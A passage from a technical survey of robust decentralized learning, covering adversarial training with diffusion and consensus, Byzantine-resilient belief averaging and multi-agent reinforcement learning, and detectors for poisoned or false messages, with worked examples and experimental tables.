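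If x = (3, 4), a = (1, 0.5) and y = 1, the margin is 5. With ε = 1, the worst ℓ2 perturbation is (−0.6, −0.8), which lowers the margin by 5 and puts the example on the boundary. The worst ℓ∞ perturbation is (−1, −1), which lowers the margin by 7 and causes an error. The difference is much larger in high dimensions. If a linear model gave a weight of 0.1 to each of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 photograph, changing every number by 0.03 could move the score by 9.2.

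For squared loss, ½(x·a − y)², the worst ℓ2 perturbation pushes the prediction away from the label by ε‖x‖. It points along x if the prediction is too high and against x if it is too low.

Neural networks have no exact formula for the worst-case perturbation v. Agents usually approximate the loss near the input a as a linear function, which gives v = ε∇_a ℓ/‖∇_a ℓ‖ for the ℓ2 norm and v = ε sign(∇_a ℓ) for the ℓ∞ norm. These single-step methods are called the fast gradient method (FGM) and the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), respectively. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and, whenever the perturbation exceeds the bound, replaces it with the nearest permitted one. PGD finds stronger perturbations but requires more computation. For logistic regression, a single step gives the exact worst-case perturbation because the input affects the loss only through a linear score.

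### Danskin's theorem

To train on the worst case, an agent needs the gradient of F_k with respect to its model x. The worst perturbation v changes with x, but by Danskin's theorem the agent can ignore that dependence when computing the gradient. It finds the worst v for its current model, holds v fixed, and takes the ordinary gradient of the loss at a + v. This works because v already maximizes the loss, so the small change in v that follows a small change in x has no first-order effect on the loss. If the original loss is convex in x, the robust loss is too.

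The exception is when perturbations tie for the highest loss. For instance, a model with one parameter x and squared loss may have a training example with a = 1, y = 2 and ε = 0.1. At x = 2 the prediction is correct, and the perturbations 0.1 and −0.1 both raise the loss to 0.02, with gradients of 0.22 and −0.18. The robust loss has a kink at this point, so it has no single slope, and every number from −0.18 to 0.22 is a valid substitute, called a subgradient. Because this range includes 0, x = 2 minimizes the robust loss.

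A tiny change in x around 2 thus makes the gradient jump by 0.4. Standard convergence proofs rule out such jumps by assuming that the gradient changes at most in proportion to the change in the model. Cao and colleagues use a weaker condition that allows an additional jump of order ε.

### Training step by step

In adversarial diffusion, every round goes as follows:

1. Agent i draws a batch of B examples from its own data.
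2. For each example, it computes the worst perturbation v it can find within ε_i, using its current model x_i(t), and adds v to the features.
3. It averages the loss gradients on the perturbed examples, takes a step against the result and then averages models with its neighbours, as in ordinary diffusion.

Adversarial consensus training puts the same gradient into the consensus update instead.

The perturbed examples never leave the agent, so messages are the same length as in ordinary training and only local computation increases. A single-step attack needs one extra gradient per example, which roughly doubles the computation of ordinary training, and a ten-step attack multiplies it by about eleven.

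*Multi-Agent Adversarial Training Using Diffusion Learning* (Cao, Rizk and colleagues, 2023) first analysed the diffusion version for agents with the same ℓ2 bound and data distribution. The longer analysis covers both versions and allows data, norms and bounds to differ between agents.

### How close the network gets to the robust optimum

The next table lists the guarantees for small η. O(η) means at most a constant times η, N is the number of rounds, and ε is the largest ε_k on the network.

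| Losses | Perturbations | What the analysis bounds | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex | Exact and unique | Mean-square distance from the optimum, in the long run | O(η) |
| Strongly convex | Approximate | The same | O(η) + O(ε) |
| Convex | Exact and unique | Loss above the minimum, averaged over the run | O(1/(ηN)) + O(η) |
| Non-convex | Approximate | Squared gradient of a smoothed loss, averaged over the run | O(1/(ηN)) + O(η) + O(ε²) |

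If every loss has curvature of at least μ, each round multiplies the mean-square distance by roughly 1 − 2μη until it reaches the bound.

The last row uses a smoothed loss because a non-convex robust loss F can have kinks where it has no gradient. The smoothed loss at x is the minimum of F(z) + (L + ½)‖x − z‖² over all z. If the gradient of the smoothed loss is small at x, then x is close to a point where F is nearly flat.

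The terms in ε come from failing to find the worst perturbation, so more training does not remove them. The O(ε) bound for strongly convex losses is probably pessimistic. Two perturbations within the bound differ by at most 2ε, so using the wrong one changes a gradient by at most 2Lε. At distance d from the optimum, the gradient of a strongly convex loss has norm at least μd. The two balance when d is of order ε, so the squared distance is of order ε² rather than ε. In both cases, ε is the maximum over all agents, so one agent with a very large bound weakens the guarantee for the entire network.

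These results show that the method converges to a sensible solution, but they cannot be used to predict a neural network's accuracy under attack, because the constants are unknown and the perturbations used in practice are not tiny.

### Thirty agents on digits, twenty-five on photographs

Cao and colleagues began with logistic regression on 20 agents, which learned to tell 0s from 1s and airplanes from cars. The error of ordinarily trained networks rose rapidly as the perturbations grew, and adversarial training slowed the rise. They also tried DeepFool, an attack that looks for the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary. As expected, it was never more damaging than the exact worst perturbation.

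The more interesting experiments used convolutional neural networks, the standard type for images. Thirty agents split the MNIST digits and twenty-five split the CIFAR-10 photographs, so each agent had about 2,000 images. The perturbation bounds were 2 (ℓ2) and 0.3 (ℓ∞) for the digits, and 0.5 and 0.03 for the photographs. The table shows the percentage of test images misclassified under multi-step attacks, averaged over the agents. The "alone" agents trained adversarially without exchanging anything, and the centralized model trained adversarially on all the data.

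| Training | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 100 | 100 | 99 | 100 |
| Adversarial, alone | 26.00 | 24.58 | 66.36 | 84.09 |
| Adversarial, centralized | 14.08 | 9.87 | 44.96 | 69.52 |
| Adversarial, consensus | 13.84 | 8.16 | 38.53 | 57.78 |
| Adversarial, diffusion | 13.81 | 8.76 | 39.87 | 60.95 |

Cooperation clearly helps. Most of that gain presumably comes from having 25 or 30 times as much data.

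Centralized training used the same data and involved no disagreement between agents, yet surprisingly its error on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack was 8.6 points higher than that of diffusion and 11.7 points higher than that of consensus. Cao and colleagues note that the corresponding gap in accuracy on clean images after ordinary training is only about one point. On MNIST the gaps are under two points.

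Cao and colleagues also tested DeepFool and the fast minimum-norm attack (FMN), which both search for small perturbations that cause an error. The centralized model did worse than both networks in all twelve combinations of dataset, norm and attack. PGD was not always the most damaging attack. On MNIST with the ℓ2 norm, FMN raised diffusion's error from 13.81% to 16.96%.

The CIFAR-10 results leave more doubt because, to save computation, the agents trained against single-step attacks there, whereas on MNIST they trained against multi-step ones. Single-step training is known to fail in some cases, producing a model that resists single-step attacks but has almost no defence against multi-step ones. The networks kept some accuracy under multi-step attacks, so they did not fail completely. But their biggest advantage over centralized training appeared on CIFAR-10, where the training attacks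 were weakest. Single-step training may have worked particularly badly for the central learner, and these results cannot separate that effect from a benefit of the graph.

### When only half the agents train adversarially

Adversarial training is expensive, and some participants may not bother. Cao and colleagues therefore trained networks in which half the agents used only clean images. They also tried networks in which half used ℓ2 perturbations and half used ℓ∞ perturbations. These are the errors for diffusion under the same attacks as before:

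| Agents' training | MNIST, ℓ2 | MNIST, ℓ∞ | CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All adversarial, same norm | 13.81 | 8.76 | 39.87 | 60.95 |
| Half adversarial, half clean | 15.01 | 11.14 | 46.70 | 69.01 |
| Half ℓ2, half ℓ∞ | 9.81 | 22.42 | 37.57 | 65.94 |

The agents that train on clean images gain robustness from those that train adversarially. On MNIST, the average error of 11% to 15% is enough to establish this, because it would be at least 50% if half the agents misclassified every attacked image, as agents in a clean network do. Even on CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ attack, the half-adversarial network made about as few errors as the fully adversarial central model and far fewer than agents that trained adversarially on their own.

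Under the small-ε approximation above, such a network with equal influence weights trains against roughly half the bound. Cao and colleagues found that robustness fell modestly on the digits and more on the photographs, while accuracy on clean images improved somewhat, which is the usual trade-off in adversarial training.

Mixing the norms improved resistance to ℓ2 attacks and weakened resistance to ℓ∞ attacks, probably because the perturbations differ in length. On MNIST, the agents with the ℓ∞ bound trained against perturbations of length up to 8.4, which more than prepared them for an ℓ2 attack of length 2. The agents with the ℓ2 bound never trained against anything close to a full ℓ∞ attack, and they diluted the training of the agents that had.

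### Do networks find flatter minima?

Cao and colleagues suggest that decentralized training is more robust because it finds flatter minima, where the loss rises more slowly when the parameters change. Earlier work had linked flat minima to better performance on new data and to robustness.

Cao, Yuan and Sayed (2025), in *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms*, worked out a mechanism. A training method that keeps getting knocked away from sharp minima is more likely to end in a flat one. They start all agents near a local minimum x* of the average robust loss F and define escaping efficiency as the agents' average expected value of F(x_i) − F(x*) some rounds later. Apart from smaller terms, it is

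- (η/B) e for centralized training
- (η/B) e + η² f_dif for diffusion
- (η/B) e + η² f_con for consensus,

where B is the number of examples per agent in a batch and 0 ≤ f_dif ≤ f_con.

The shared term comes from gradient noise. The extra terms come from disagreement, because each agent's gradient at x* still pulls it towards its own data. The three-agent path shows the same ordering, although it has only one minimum and so no other minimum to escape to. At η = 0.1 and without noise, the agents' average excess loss settles at 0.16 under consensus and 0.08 under diffusion, while a central learner reaches 0.

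The result requires large batches, with 1/B at most of order η, because otherwise gradient noise outweighs the extra terms. The agents' data must also differ, since the extra terms vanish if every local gradient is zero at x*. The result assumes that ε is at most of order η², although the proof also works under the weaker condition that ε is at most of order η^(8/7). The analysis also assumes a symmetric W, a unique worst perturbation for every example, and similar curvature at all agents.

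The experiments do not comfortably meet these conditions. Sixteen agents trained large image networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with an initial step size of 0.1, which makes η² equal to 0.01. Every bound tested was larger: 3/255 and 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, and 128/255 in the ℓ2 norm. Because the constants are unknown, this does not prove a violation, but it gives little reason to expect the theorem to apply. The agents also received random shares of the same dataset, so their data differed only by chance.

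Even so, the pattern appeared for the two milder bounds. Cao, Yuan and Sayed plotted how the training loss rose in random directions around each trained model. For these bounds, the decentralized models were flatter than the centralized one, and consensus gave flatter models than diffusion. At 8/255 the pattern broke down, and some of the diffusion models were clearly sharper than the centralized one. The mild bounds allow perturbations of length up to 0.50 and 0.65, and the strong one allows 1.74, so the breakdown at least agrees with the theory's restriction to small ε.

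But the decentralized models remained more robust at 8/255, so flatness cannot be the main reason there. A simpler explanation is that the central learner may have been poorly optimized. It pooled the batches of all sixteen agents into a batch of 2,048 or 4,096 images, and with plain stochastic gradient descent it fitted even the training data poorly. If poor optimization is the cause, a better optimizer should narrow the gap.

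The following table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with perturbations of size 8/255 and 128 images per agent in each batch. All the models trained against ten-step perturbations, which removes the doubt about single-step training. They were tested with AutoAttack, a standard and much stronger combination of attacks. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances clean accuracy against robustness. Each method's figure is for the model that did best on a validation set.

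| Training method | Centralized | Consensus | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 35.90 | 44.33 | 43.31 |
| With momentum | 40.12 | 42.31 | 42.09 |
| TRADES with momentum | 43.20 | 46.18 | 46.12 |

Momentum cuts the advantage of consensus over centralized training from 8.4 points to 2.2. A small advantage remains throughout the experiments, though in one CIFAR-100 comparison diffusion and centralized training differ by only 0.01 points. The accuracies behind these figures are also all below the roughly 51% that centralized training usually reaches with small batches, according to Cao, Yuan and Sayed. These results suggest that decentralized training handles very large total batches better, but it has not been shown to beat a central learner free to choose its batch size.

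Whether consensus or diffusion performs better is less settled. *Performance Guarantees of Distributed Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Cao, 2025) reports that in ordinary training, consensus finds flatter minima but diffusion classifies more accurately because it gets closer to the minimum it finds. Under attack, consensus performed slightly better with plain gradient descent, and the two were about equal with momentum.

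Diffusion also lost more accuracy than centralized training when training ran too long. With plain gradient descent, its accuracy under AutoAttack fell from 43.31% for the best model to 38.72% for the final one, while the centralized model's accuracy hardly changed. *Stability and Generalization of Adversarial Diffusion Training* (2025) bounds the gap between performance on training data and on new data for any graph, but only for convex losses, so the bound does not cover these neural networks.

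### The assumption of honest messages

Adversarial training protects a model against altered inputs but not against altered messages between agents. Cao and colleagues state that they do not address Byzantine agents, and their algorithms combine models by a plain weighted average. A single stubborn agent can therefore still pull all the others towards a model that is easy to fool.

A robust aggregator can replace the weighted average as a defence, but it and adversarial training can weaken each other. Agents with different bounds ε_k compute different gradients even on identical data, which adds to the heterogeneity ξ. If only one agent in a neighbourhood trains adversarially, its parameters may often be the highest or the lowest, and a trimmed mean would then discard them and the robustness gained from that training.

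## Agents that agree on a hypothesis or a policy

Besides the parameters of a classifier, agents can average their beliefs about which of several hypotheses is true, or their estimates of the reward a team will earn. False evidence about a hypothesis can accumulate until every agent is certain of the wrong answer, and false estimates of reward change how the other agents act.

### Averaging beliefs

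Suppose that exactly one of m hypotheses is true and that every agent makes a new private observation in each round. Agent i assigns hypothesis h a probability p_i(h), its belief in h. It also knows P_i(s | h), the probability that it observes s if h is true. A fully Bayesian agent would have to infer other agents' observations from its neighbours' beliefs, without counting any observation twice. Su and Vaidya (2016) point out in *Defending Non-Bayesian Learning against Adversarial Attacks* that this takes too much memory and computation for many applications.

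In 2012 Ali Jadbabaie and colleagues proposed a simpler method, non-Bayesian social learning, in which each agent applies Bayes' rule to its own observations and uses DeGroot's averaging for everything else. In a widely studied version, the agents average the logarithms of their beliefs:

log p_i(h; t+1) = Σ_j w_ij log p_j(h; t) + log P_i(s_i(t+1) | h) + constant.

The constant is the same for every h and makes the beliefs sum to one. With two hypotheses, A and B, each agent needs only one number, u_i = log₂ [p_i(A)/p_i(B)]. At u_i = 0 the agent considers both equally likely, and each increase of 1 doubles the odds on A. The constant cancels, which leaves

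u_i(t+1) = Σ_j w_ij u_j(t) + e_i(t+1).

Here e_i is the base-2 logarithm of P_i(s | A)/P_i(s | B), the evidence in the new observation, measured in bits.

Suppose the three agents on the path, with their Metropolis weights, monitor a pipe. Hypothesis A is that it leaks, and B is that it does not. Agent 1's sensor gives a positive reading with probability 0.8 if there is a leak and 0.2 if there is none, so a positive reading gives log₂ 4 = 2 bits of evidence for A and a negative one gives −2. Agent 3's sensor has probabilities of 2/3 and 1/3, so its readings give 1 and −1. Agent 2's sensor is broken and gives a positive reading half the time in either case, so its readings give 0.

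| | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence in round 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| u after round 1 | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Average with neighbours | 1.33 | 0.33 | −0.67 |
| Evidence in round 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| u after round 2 | 3.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Belief in a leak | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

Agent 2 now leans towards a leak although its own sensor is useless.

Averaging leaves the π-weighted average of the u_i unchanged, as it does with models, so this average grows in each round by the π-weighted evidence. If there is a leak, the expected evidence per round is 0.8 · 2 − 0.2 · 2 = 1.2 bits for agent 1, 0 for agent 2 and 1/3 of a bit for agent 3. An agent's expected evidence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its two distributions, and it is zero only if the agent's observations have the same distribution under both hypotheses. With equal influence weights, the average u rises by (1.2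 + 0 + 0.33)/3 = 0.51 per round. Over 20 rounds it reaches about 10, or odds of more than 1,000 to 1.

### How one false sensor outweighs honest evidence

When agents train models, their own data counteract errors, so bounded false gradients usually shift the result by a limited amount. The belief update has no such correction, so evidence accumulates, and the sign of its weighted sum determines which hypothesis every agent becomes certain of.

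Suppose there is a leak and someone rigs agent 1's sensor to give only negative readings. The expected change in the average u is now (−2 + 0 + 0.33)/3 = −0.56 per round, and all three agents become certain that the pipe is sound. Since a long run of identical readings might look suspicious, the attacker can instead make the readings look exactly like those of a working sensor on a sound pipe, with one in five positive on average. The expected change is then (−1.2 + 0.33)/3 = −0.29 per round, and the agents still reach the wrong conclusion.

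In this example the attacker wins because agent 1 has the best sensor. Even when all sensors are equally good, one agent's false readings can outweigh those of several honest agents, because honest readings are noisy and false ones need not be. If every sensor is right with probability c, an honest reading provides, on average, 2c − 1 times the evidence that a rigged sensor can provide every time. One rigged agent can therefore cancel 1/(2c − 1) honest agents of equal influence, which is 1.7 agents when the sensors are 80% accurate, five at 60% and fifty at 51%.

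An attacker that controls the agent's messages has no such limit, because the logarithm of a belief falls without bound as the belief approaches zero. If agent 1 reports u = −300 to agent 2 once, agent 2's value falls by about 100 and the network average by about 33. Honest evidence would need about 65 rounds to make up the loss. Averaging the beliefs themselves, as Jadbabaie and colleagues did, avoids such large jumps, since a belief always lies between 0 and 1.

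### A rule based on whole belief vectors

Su and Vaidya propose two rules for networks with up to f Byzantine agents. Regular agents know f but not which agents are Byzantine. Under one rule, Byzantine fault-tolerant non-Bayesian learning (BFL), each agent sends its neighbours the vector of its m log-beliefs, then looks for points that are certain to lie in the convex hull of the regular agents' vectors.

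The method relies on Helge Tverberg's theorem that any (m + 1)f + 1 vectors with m entries can be split into f + 1 groups whose convex hulls have a point in common. At most f of the vectors are false, so at least one group contains no false vectors, and the common point lies in that group's hull. The agent finds such a point for every subset of (m + 1)f + 1 vectors drawn from its own and those it received. It averages these points with its own vector and adds the log-likelihood of its observations.

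BFL requires a lot of computation because agents must process many subsets. An agent with 20 vectors, five hypotheses and f = 2 must process 77,520 subsets of 13 vectors in every round, and finding even one Tverberg point can be hard. Wang, Mou and Sundaram (2022), in *Resilience for Distributed Consensus with Constraints*, replace Tverberg points with points that an agent can find by linear programming. In the same example, their method could use as few as 171 subsets, but it would then guarantee contributions from only two regular agents' vectors, one of which may be the agent's own. With 75,582 subsets, it would guarantee contributions from eight.

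BFL also differs from the ordinary update in that each round it adds the log-likelihood of all the agent's observations so far, not only the latest. Su and Vaidya say this simplifies the analysis with Byzantine agents. They also prove that, when no agent is faulty, beliefs in false hypotheses fall with high probability like e^(−Ct²) after t rounds, where C is a constant, compared with only e^(−Ct) under the ordinary rule.

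The agents gain this speed by counting each early observation again in every later round, not by having extra information. With honest sensors and equal influence, the average u of the three agents monitoring the pipe would be about 107 bits after 20 rounds, while an observer with all their readings would have only about 31 bits of evidence. The agents still reach the right answer, but their beliefs are badly overconfident as probabilities. The ordinary rule underestimates the evidence, at 10 bits, because it averages the agents' evidence instead of adding it.

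The theorem's constants are also very conservative. For three agents with these sensors, its 95% confidence guarantee starts only after about 79,000 rounds.

### Who must be able to tell the hypotheses apart

Without attackers, a connected network can learn the true hypothesis if, for every false one, at least one agent's observations distinguish the two. With attackers, this condition is not enough, because the only agent that can distinguish them may be Byzantine, or its neighbours may discard its messages as outliers.

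Su and Vaidya state the stronger condition in terms of reduced graphs. A reduced graph is what remains after removing all Byzantine agents and then up to mf further incoming links at each regular agent. A source component is a group of agents that can all reach one another and that receives nothing from outside. BFL works if every reduced graph has exactly one source component and the agents in it can jointly rule out every false hypothesis. The other agents receive information from the source component but cannot send any back, so their evidence cannot help its agents rule out false hypotheses.

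The number of links to delete grows with m because BFL handles all m beliefs together. Under the pairwise rule, each agent instead keeps a separate log-ratio for each ordered pair of hypotheses. For each pair, it drops the f highest and f lowest values it receives, averages the rest with its own, and adds the log-likelihood ratio of all its observations so far. Because the agent trims single numbers, the reduced graphs lose at most f links per agent, however many hypotheses there are.

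In a fully linked network of 12 agents with one attacker and five hypotheses, BFL's condition requires at least seven agents that can tell each pair of hypotheses apart, while the pairwise rule requires three. Two would be too few because one of them might be the attacker, and the uninformed agents could not determine which. The pairwise rule also needs far less computation, since sorting the values for every pair takes on the order of m² n log n operations per agent and round, where m is the number of hypotheses and n the number of agents.

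Su and Vaidya show that the pairwise rule's condition is the weakest possible for any rule that relies on consensus. The rule works against rigged sensors as well as false messages. Suppose five agents are all linked to each other and have sensors that are 60% accurate. If one sensor is rigged, it outweighs the other four under plain averaging, but the four regular agents learn the truth under the pairwise rule with f = 1.

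### Learning the truth without consensus

Agents can learn the truth without being able to agree on arbitrary values. Vyavahare, Su and Vaidya (2019) prove this for BFL in *Distributed Learning with Adversarial Agents Under Relaxed Network Condition*. They allow a reduced graph to have several source components if each can identify the truth by itself and every agent outside them receives information from at least one.

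If two groups of honest agents have no link between them, and one group starts at 0 and the other at 1, averaging can never bring them to the same value. But if each group has good enough sensors, both will conclude that the pipe leaks, because their observations come from the same pipe. Two unlinked groups training a common model on different data would not agree, since each would find the optimum for its own data.

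A designer can choose between better links and better sensors, because with fewer links, each group must have enough evidence of its own. Vyavahare and colleagues show that their condition is sufficient but leave open whether it is necessary.

### Averaging a team's estimates of reward

In reinforcement learning, agents learn from the results of their actions instead of from labelled examples. In the cooperative problem considered here, all agents see the state of a shared environment, such as the positions of several robots. Each agent chooses actions according to its policy, which gives the probability of each action in each state, and receives a private reward. The shared goal is to maximise the average of all the agents' rewards over time, with later rewards counting for less.

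An agent cannot compute this average because it observes only its own reward. In the consensus actor-critic algorithm, which Kaiqing Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2018, agents estimate the average together. Agent i keeps separate sets of parameters for a critic, a reward model and an actor. The critic, with parameters v_i, estimates V(s; v_i), the future team-average reward from state s. The reward model estimates the team's average reward for the current actions. The actor is the agent's policy.

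A round takes agent i from state s to state s′ with a private reward of r_i. The agent then does the following:

1. It computes the critic's error, r_i + κV(s′; v_i) − V(s; v_i), where κ is the discount applied to later rewards. It changes v_i to reduce this error, and it moves its reward model towards r_i.
2. It computes the error again with the reward model's estimate in place of r_i. If the result is positive, the team did better than expected, so the agent makes its latest action more likely in state s. If the result is negative, it makes the action less likely.
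3. It averages the parameters of its critic and reward model with those of its neighbours. It keeps its policy and its rewards to itself.

The policies change more slowly than the critics, so the critics can track the policies. In the first step each agent learns from its own reward, and the averaging then combines what they learn into an estimate for the team. By the same argument as for models, the agents learn to predict the π-weighted average of their rewards, which is the plain average if W is doubly stochastic.

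### One agent that makes the others work for it

*Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta, 2021) studies an agent that follows this algorithm but skips the averaging. The agent trains its critic and reward model on its own rewards, real or invented, and sends the results to its neighbours.

The adversary has all the influence weight, like an agent that repeats a fixed value. Its estimates change as it learns, but more slowly as the step sizes shrink, so the gap between them and the other agents' estimates closes. Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta prove that for fixed policies and linear models, all critics and reward models converge to those that the adversary learns from its own rewards. The other agents then use these estimates to update their policies, so the whole network optimises the adversary's objective, at least locally and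 as far as the models are accurate.

Suppose three agents can move left together, for rewards of 0, 4 and 5, or right together, for rewards of 3, 0 and 0. The team averages are 3 and 1, so honest agents learn to go left. If agent 1 does not average its estimates with the others', agents 2 and 3 come to believe that the team average is 0 on the left and 3 on the right, so they learn to go right, where they earn nothing.

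Figura, Kosaraju and Gupta tested the attack on a 6 × 6 grid with five agents, one of them the adversary. Each agent had a target cell. Its reward at each step was minus its distance to the target in cells, minus the number of agents it collided with. All agents were linked to each other, and the honest ones gave every agent's estimates a weight of 1/5. The agents trained for 200 episodes of at most 1,000 steps, starting from random positions.

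All five agents learned nearly optimal policies and reached their targets when none was adversarial. When one was an adversary, only it did so, and the other four performed poorly. The paper shows learning curves and sample end positions, but does not quantify the loss in reward or mention repeated runs. The agents used neural networks with two hidden layers, which the theorem does not cover.

The adversary's reward depends on its own position and on whether anyone collides with it, so the honest agents learn to stay out of its way but have no reason to reach their own targets. This missing incentive probably causes most of the harm in this experiment. An adversary that made up its rewards could teach the honest agents more harmful behavior.

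### Trimming predictions instead of parameters

Trimming each of the critic's parameters separately limits the attack, but a Byzantine agent can still choose values within the allowed range that add up to a large error. Suppose the current state has features (1, 1), so that a linear critic estimates its value as the sum of two parameters. Three regular agents hold the parameters (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1), so each estimates 2. A Byzantine agent sends (2, 2). Dropping the highest and lowest value of each parameter leaves an average of (1.5, 1.5), which raises the estimate to 3. Trimming the four estimates (2, 2, 2 and 4) instead would give 2.

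Figura, Lin and colleagues (2021) use this idea in *Resilient Consensus-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*. An agent projects each parameter vector it receives onto the features of the current state, which gives a single number, and uses that number to estimate the neighbour's prediction error. The agent then drops the H highest and H lowest errors, averages the rest and uses the result to update its own critic. A Byzantine neighbour can therefore influence only one number per step, however many parameters it sends. The method requires all agents to use the same features.

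If every regular agent has at most H Byzantine neighbours and the network is (2H + 1)-robust, the regular agents' estimates are guaranteed to agree and stay bounded. If the Byzantine agents' policies also settle, the regular agents' policies come within a bounded distance of a local optimum, but an attacker has no reason to let its policy settle. The optimum is also defined with the Byzantine agents' behaviour held fixed. If a hostile robot blocks a doorway, the best the others can learn is to work around it, because no aggregation rule can undo what it does in the environment.

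Some error is unavoidable. *On the Hardness of Decentralized Multi-Agent Policy Evaluation under Byzantine Attacks* (2024) proves that no algorithm can recover the value function for the plain average of all regular agents' rewards. Even with unequal weights, no algorithm can guarantee that more than N − f of the N regular agents' rewards receive nonzero weight. With ten regular agents and f = 2, the rewards of two of them may have no effect on what the team learns.

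### Exact results when only the links are attacked

Agents can do better if they are all honest and an attacker can only alter or block messages in transit. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) gives a method for this case in which the agents share a table with the value of every action in every state, and proves that all agents still learn the optimal values. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee and Panagou, 2026) extends the method to the actor-critic algorithm. With linear models, the agents reach the same estimates as they would without an attack.

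The method compares copies of each agent's parameters instead of trimming. Each agent sends its parameters to its neighbours, which pass them on to their neighbours. In a fully linked network of five agents, each agent receives four copies of every other agent's parameters, one directly and three through other agents. If the attacker can alter at most one transmission per step, at least three of the four copies are correct, so the agent accepts a version only if it arrives at least three times.

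Trimming can leave one agent using a neighbour's values while the neighbour ignores the agent's own, which breaks double stochasticity and biases the average. Comparing copies avoids this if the network meets two conditions. Let F be the largest number of transmissions the attacker can alter per step, and let r be a number greater than 2F. First, every pair of agents must share either at least r routes of one or two hops or at most r − 2F − 1 such routes. Second, the pairs with at least r routes must connect the whole network. Any two agents then either both accept each other's values or both reject them. Designers can check these conditions in polynomial time, while checking r-robustness is generally intractable on large networks.

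The guarantee covers few attacks, however, because F is the number of altered transmissions in the whole network. With 22 agents, all linked to each other, the guarantee allows at most ten altered transmissions out of 924 per step. The agents also have to relay everything they receive. Digital signatures would expose altered messages with less overhead, though they would not restore blocked ones.

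Neither signatures nor extra copies would stop the adversary on the grid. It sends every neighbour the same estimates, so all the copies match.

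## Finding the compromised agent and keeping data private

A robust aggregator limits the effect of each message one round at a time. A detector accumulates evidence about a neighbour over many messages, and eventually excludes it or raises an alarm. This helps most when the attacker's changes are small. Suppose an attacker adds 0.5 to every message, while honest messages fluctuate independently with a standard deviation of 1. No single message looks odd, so a filter lets them all through. But the average of 100 messages has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so the shift is five standard deviations. Excluding the attacker also removes the error that filters leave. However, a detector may exclude an honest agent and permanently lose its data.

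### Early tests for injected data

The early detectors come from distributed estimation, where all agents measure the same unknown quantity. In *Resilient Distributed Estimation Through Adversary Detection* (2018), Yuan Chen, Soummya Kar and José Moura had each agent compare its estimate with its neighbours' and raise a flag if the distance exceeded a threshold that shrinks over time. They proved that if the regular agents are connected and their sensors jointly determine the true value, those agents either find it or detect an attacker. In 2019 they used a form of filtering to handle sensors that report false measurements, with agents scaling down any measurement too far from their current estimate.

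The distance test works because honest agents' estimates of a single quantity converge. When agents learn with a constant step size, their models stay apart even if every agent is honest, and corrupt data can bring the models closer together. On the three-agent path, diffusion leaves neighbours' models 0.5 apart with clean data and 0.25 apart when agent 1's mean is moved to 9. A threshold of 0.4 would therefore raise an alarm on the clean network and miss the poisoned one.

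### VALID: a good model or an alarm

*VALID* (Bakshi, Ghasvarianjahromi and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea of an alarm to agents with different data. If all agents are honest, the protocol must find the global optimum. If some are Byzantine, the honest agents must either raise an alarm or reach an admissible model, one that would be optimal for some plausible data held by the Byzantine agents.

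Training is ordinary decentralized SGD, except that agents send their gradients along with their models. Afterwards they check three things:

1. Each agent sent the same messages to all its neighbours, and its models follow the update rule.
2. The agents' final gradients average to almost zero.
3. The average squared length of these gradients is at most ξ², a limit on heterogeneity that the agents know in advance.

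For the first check, agents compare random weighted sums of the messages instead of the full record. Because the update rule is linear, the sums must obey it too. Attackers must commit to their sums before they learn the other agents' random weights, so an inconsistency is very unlikely to go unnoticed.

However, nobody can check that a gradient comes from real data. On the path, the honest gradients at the optimum are 3, 0 and −3, with an average square of 6, so let ξ² = 6. Agent 1 can then claim any mean from 0 to 9, which puts the common model anywhere between 3 and 6, and still pass all three checks. The poisoned mean of 9 is just inside the limit. If agent 1 claims a mean of 51 to bring everyone to 20, the average square is 482, which sets off the alarm. Repeating the value 9 in every round also fails, because agent 1 would have to report a gradient close to −9 to satisfy the update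 rule, and that raises the average square to 42.

Bakshi and colleagues prove that no protocol with the same guarantee for honest networks can do better. An attacker can lead the agents to any admissible model without raising an alarm, as long as some dataset produces the gradients the attack needs. The choice of the limit ξ² therefore matters. A limit below 6 would cause a false alarm in the honest path network, while a cautious limit of 12 would let agent 1 move the model anywhere from 2.2 to 6.8.

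VALID sets no limit on the number of attackers, as long as the honest agents remain connected without them. The proof also requires strongly convex losses. The alarm indicates that an attacker is present but does not identify it, so a single attacker can halt training at any time. Bakshi and colleagues suggest that the agents could then switch to a robust aggregator.

Bakshi and colleagues tested VALID on handwritten digits with two fully linked groups of ten agents, joined by two links. The groups had different classes of rotated images. Without an attacker, VALID did better than two robust rules, one based on the median and one called UBAR. When one agent added random noise to its parameters, VALID's checks detected the attack, but its accuracy fell as the noise grew, while the robust rules held up. This evidence is limited because the researchers tuned the detector's sensitivity until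 it raised no alarm on the attack-free data, so the experiment cannot measure the false alarm rate. Random noise is also much easier to detect than a plausible false dataset, and neural networks do not satisfy the convexity assumption.

### Identifying attackers statistically

*Toward Exact Convergence in Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Learning* aims to name the attackers and remove them. The agents first train with a robust aggregator until their models nearly agree. Each agent then splits some held-out examples into two halves, computes a gradient on each half and sends both to its neighbours. Agent i computes a robust mean ĝ of the first-half gradients and gives neighbour j the score

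S_ij = (g_j^(1) − ĝ) · (g_j^(2) − ĝ),

where g_j^(1) and g_j^(2) are j's two gradients. (A further matrix can rescale the directions.) If j is honest and has the same kind of data as everyone else, its deviations from ĝ are independent noise, so the score is about as likely to be negative as positive. If j's data are corrupt, both halves deviate in the same direction and the score is large and positive.

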